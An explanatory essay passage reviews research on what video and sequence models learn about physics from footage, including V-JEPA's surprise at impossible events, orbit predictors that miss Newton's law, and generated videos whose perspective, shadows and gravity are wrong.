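titotal also asked how an AI could ever know that it had reached the bottom level of reality, since people don't know this about their own universe. One commenter suggested making the conclusions conditional, so that the observer works out what the laws would be if its input came directly from the physical world. That is a sensible way to handle gravity. The observer needs no such condition to conclude that the apple is round and lit from above, because the artist's model has those properties too.

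## What video models learn from footage and get wrong in their own videos

A video generator is a network whose millions or billions of internal numbers were adjusted during training on footage. Unlike a renderer, which draws an apple from a scene model that somebody built, it has no explicit scene model, so most of what it contains about space, light or gravity comes from the background structure of that footage. These networks test in practice how much of this structure a learner can pick up. They provide little evidence of how few frames an observer needs, because they learn from millions of frames and Yudkowsky's observer has three.

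### Two ways to learn from video

One training method hides part of a clip and makes the network predict it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that works this way but doesn't predict pixels. An encoder turns each part of the clip into a list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor then uses the representation of the visible part to estimate that of the hidden part. Training reduces the error

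|p(f(visible)) − f′(hidden)|

where f is the encoder, p is the predictor, f′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the bars mean adding up the differences while ignoring minus signs. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) and the hidden part's representation is (0.3, 0.7), the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will flutter. A network that predicts pixels has to guess at the leaves anyway, whereas an encoder can leave them out and keep the tree's position. The encoder could also give every clip the same numbers, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Taking the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder helps prevent this.

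The other method trains a network to produce the clip itself. Most video generators that use it are diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the whole clip. An opening frame or a written description usually guides the result.

So the network learns which continuations are probable. If it assigns probability P to the real continuation, someone with the network could encode that continuation in about −log₂ P bits, so better prediction means a shorter description of the footage. But this count leaves out the bits needed to describe the network itself, which an ideal observer would have to include.

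### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them an impossible event and measuring how long they look at it. Garrido and colleagues adapted this test for V-JEPA. They used pairs of clips that were alike except that one broke a physical rule. In the impossible clip, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. V-JEPA predicted the representation of upcoming frames from earlier ones, and the researchers called its prediction error "surprise". They counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip produced more surprise than the possible one.

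Without any training for the task, V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% on each. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the number of preceding frames that gave the highest score for each kind of rule.

The results varied a lot between rules. The table compares a smaller version of V-JEPA, trained only on tutorial videos, with untrained networks.

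| Rule | Test set | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects fall downwards and not upwards | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Moving objects keep moving | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

Training made no significant difference for collisions or for the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other. It also made no difference for gravity in InfLevel-lab. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects may seldom interact in the training videos, and that V-JEPA's limited frame rate and its clips of three or four seconds may hold it back. They add that a learner may have to handle objects to find out how they interact, which is close to what Poincaré proposed about space.

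V-JEPA still chose correctly for more than 70% of the IntPhys pairs when it was trained on only 128 hours of the tutorials, repeated many times, instead of the full collection of about 15 years. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount, since the network scored close to chance when trained on short clips of people handling objects.

This is good evidence that an observer doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to learn that they persist. It is weaker evidence that predicting representations works better than predicting pixels. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks, but it had also trained on different videos. V-JEPA's prediction errors also don't show that it has learned a law of physics. A network can produce a large error when a ball floats even if nothing in the network specifies how fast the ball should have fallen.

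### Depth and lighting inside the network

Researchers can look for more specific knowledge in a network's internal values. To test for depth, they record these values for many pictures where they know the depth of each point. They then fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts depth from the values, and try it on new pictures. If the formula works on those too, the values contain information about depth.

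*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found that picture generators represent depth, surface direction, albedo and which objects support others. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies that separated lighting from geometry. These generators learned to make pictures, whereas VGGT and similar reconstruction networks learn to output depth from labels. Depth and lighting seem useful enough for making pictures that the generators learned to represent them.

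But fitting the formula requires knowing the right depths, so an observer without that knowledge couldn't read them out this way. A successful formula also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that many different descriptions of a situation may be predictable from the same internal values, and this kind of test can't identify which one guides the output.

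### Good predictions from the wrong rule

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained the generators from scratch on simulated clips of flat, coloured shapes. In the simplest clips, a ball moved sideways at constant speed. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame clip. The researchers measured the ball's speed in the generated frames.

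After 3 million training clips, the average error was 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself. Outside the range it was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data and larger networks did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For one medium-sized network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

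Further tests suggested that the generators were imitating the most similar training clips. When Kang and colleagues trained one only on very slow and very fast balls, it tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of the two groups. Another, trained only on fast balls moving in either direction, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls as soon as the given frames ended, in all 1,400 tests.

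An observer that favored short descriptions would do better here. "The speed stays the same" takes only a few symbols and covers every speed, whereas a network with 310 million adjustable values takes about 5 billion bits to state at 16 bits each. Both predict almost equally well within the training range, so training on prediction alone does not push the network toward the short rule. Udrescu and Tegmark's program penalized complicated rules and found each law of motion from 3,000 to 5,000 frames. Kang and colleagues' largest training set for a ball at constant speed contained 96 million frames. The two projects used different tests, but the comparison suggests that a preference for simple rules would help the generators more than extra data would.

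Real footage is also far more varied than these clips, so a generator trained on it may seldom have to produce anything outside the range it has seen. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the slow and fast balls, the generator handled most of the speeds in between correctly. They also made more complicated scenes, each with a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, for a total of 70 combinations. Human judges found 67% of the generator's clips of new combinations physically implausible after it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% after it had trained on 60.

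Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguity in the pictures. When a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel, the frames didn't show whether the ball would fit through, and even perfect knowledge of mechanics wouldn't resolve that ambiguity.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. They supplied the positions as numbers, which gave the network an easier start than video because it didn't have to find objects among pixels. It learned to predict each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

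They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. If it had worked out Newton's law, it should have needed very few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for formulas that summarised the predicted forces in five different samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's, and three didn't include the distance between the planet and its star. The same search found the correct law when it used predictions from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

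Orbits can be predicted without any notion of force. Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and a network that continues an ellipse will correctly predict where the planet goes next. Part of the test may also have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, just as an apple's mass doesn't affect its fall. A network that is given only positions can therefore learn very little about the planet's mass. This doesn't explain why the predicted forces were also poor for our own solar system, where the extra training included 1% of the true values.

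In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own set of random starting values. The network had to learn that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, much as an observer with shuffled pixels must work out which ones are neighbours. It only partly succeeded. A weighted sum of the values for each bin recovered the bin's position with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. The network could hardly have found a law that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

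Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how far back it could look. Over short intervals, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions and its acceleration:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

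The same formula works for the apple that has dropped 0, 5 and 20 pixels in successive frames. With an acceleration of 10 pixels per frame squared, its next position is 2 × 20 − 5 + 10 = 45 pixels. A network given a thousand earlier positions can continue the curve without working out the acceleration, but when the window was short, the network came to represent the forces.

This persuasively answers the idea that such networks can't find Newtonian forces. But people chose the short window because they already knew that mechanics works this way, and Udrescu and Tegmark had built in a similar assumption. An observer new to the world would have to discover this without help, perhaps by noticing that a rule that uses two positions is shorter than one that uses a thousand.

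### Perspective and shadows in generated pictures

A generator's output is also a kind of simulated image, and an observer could examine it for the cues that a camera or renderer would produce. Perspective is one of the easiest to check. Suppose a straight line in the scene starts at (X, Y, Z) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After a distance t along it, the sideways position in the picture is

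f(X + ta)/(Z + tc)

which approaches fa/c as t grows. The starting point has dropped out, so all lines with the same direction head for the same place, called their vanishing point. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, level lines that run one metre to the right for every two metres of depth all meet 500 pixels to the right of the centre.

Shadows follow a similar rule. Lines drawn in the picture from the tip of each post's shadow to the top of the post must all meet at one point or be parallel, because the real lines all run towards the sun. A renderer follows both rules automatically because it calculates where each point and ray goes, while a generator has to learn them from examples.

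Sarkar and colleagues tested pictures from four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise generated pictures from their pixels. It was right 97% of the time for Kandinsky's indoor scenes, so those pictures carried traces of the generator, much as photographs carry traces of a sensor. The researchers then kept only the pictures that the classifier had misclassified or classified with low confidence.

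They then trained three other classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the straight lines in a picture, another the estimated perspective at each point, and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows. Their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where the score is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers had generated the pictures from captions of the real ones, which makes it less likely that the classifiers were only responding to differences in subject.

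Lines and shadows in these pictures differed from those in photographs, but some of the differences may not have been errors of geometry. If a generator drew fewer straight lines than usual, the classifier could use that to identify its pictures even if all the lines met at the right point. The researchers also found clear mistakes, such as shadows that pointed in inconsistent directions. These generators date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to current pictures.

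An observer that tried to locate the sun from the shadows in such a picture could get a different answer from each one. It would attribute the same disagreement in a photograph to errors in its own measurements or to a second lamp, but a generated picture may not match any possible arrangement of objects and lights.

### Predicting real experiments

Generated video also has to show things moving correctly. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) uses the example of a falling apple to show why it is hard to tell what a model has learned. The model may have learned something about motion, or it may just be following the written prompt.

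Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, wrote prompts that described the start of an event but not its outcome. They filmed 66 small experiments for a test called Physics-IQ. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second videos. A generator received either the first three seconds or a single frame and had to produce the next five seconds.

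Motamed and colleagues used four measures to compare the generated video with the real one. The most lenient measure compares where movement happens, dividing the number of pixels that move in both videos by the number that move in either. If 1,000 pixels move in the real video, 800 in the generated one and 600 in both, the score is 600/1,200 = 0.5. The other three cover when movement happens, how much there is, and how closely the pixel values match. Even two real takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so the researchers scaled the total to make a second real take score 100.

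The best of eight systems, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 for physical accuracy. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, partly because it often cut to another view, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video from a pair, it identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but eight systems are too few to rule out a fairly strong one.

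Some errors occurred because the models relied more on what videos usually show than on the frames they were given. One system turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating frames, probably because most pool tables in its training videos were green. Another was given a video of a burning match going into a glass of water, and its continuation added a candle for the match to light. AI models made the same kind of error when they described a reversed film of a building site.

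In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later found that the test caused some of the low scores. Of the 198 videos used for comparison, 69 had unclear prompts, such as one that didn't indicate how fast a ball was rolling, and 59 showed movement unrelated to the experiment. Clearer prompts raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, mainly by stopping unwanted camera movement. The Sora 2 service had also changed. Its score with the original prompts fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026.

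On the corrected test, six generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video highest. The record on the original scale had reached 62.6 by June 2026, more than twice the best score of January 2025. Rädsch and colleagues credit that record to a system by Yuan and colleagues, which combined the two training methods by guiding a generator with a network that predicts representations. The comparison predates the generators of autumn 2026, so the best current scores may well be higher.

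### Balls that fall too slowly

Physics-IQ measures how well a video matches a recording, not how strong gravity is in the video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured gravity directly. They used Blender to render sports balls at heights between 0.5 and 4 metres, gave the first frame to a generator, and timed the fall in the video it produced. A ball that falls a height h in time t has an acceleration of 2h/t². A real ball takes 0.64 seconds to fall two metres. If a generated one takes 1.49 seconds, its acceleration is 1.8 metres per second squared, close to gravity on the Moon.

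All six generators produced falls about this slow on average. Larger networks were not consistently better than smaller ones, and stating the drop height and ball size in the prompt didn't help. If the timing starts at the first frame, a ball that hangs in the air before it drops would also lower the figure.

The slow falls might also be correct gravity shown in slow motion, because a generator has no fixed frame rate or scale. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested this by speeding up all of a generator's videos by the same factor. For Wan 5B, a model from Alibaba, this raised the average acceleration to 10.2 metres per second squared, but individual videos still ranged from 1.8 to 49.

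A test with two balls avoids the problem of units altogether. If two balls start together from heights h₁ and h₂, their falling times must satisfy

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

whatever the gravity, scale or frame rate. A ball dropped from four metres takes exactly twice as long as one dropped from one metre, on the Moon as well as on Earth. The two balls should also take the same time to cover the same first stretch of their fall. The last column of the table shows how many frames longer the upper ball took on average, at 24 frames per second.

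| Generator | Average gravity (m/s²) | Median gravity (m/s²) | Delay of upper ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.77 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.03 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.22 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.22 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.71 |
| Wan 5B with extra training | 6.43 | 6.38 | −0.95 |
| Wan 14B with extra training | 5.51 | 5.63 | 0.14 |

In Google's Veo 3, the upper ball took more than a quarter of a second too long. No choice of frame rate or scale can explain this, because both balls are in the same video.

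If the ball in such a video accelerated at 1.81 metres per second squared, an observer that used the gravity ruler and assumed Earth's gravity would overestimate every size more than fivefold. An 8-centimetre apple would seem to be 43 centimetres wide. Film-makers use the same effect to make a model look large, but they apply it evenly. In the two-ball videos, the observer would get a different scale from each ball.

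Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that the causes may include slow-motion footage in the training data, compression that blurs fast movement, and training that rewards videos for looking good. The extra training in the table supports the idea that the generators could do better. It used only 100 Blender clips of single falling balls, or 4,800 frames, and adjusted a small add-on to the network. Average gravity in Wan 5B's videos rose from 18% to 66% of its true value. The improvement carried over to pairs of balls, to blocks sliding down slopes and, to a smaller degree, to 361 real videos of falling objects. The generator had already learned from ordinary footage, so the 4,800 frames don't indicate how much an observer starting from nothing would need.
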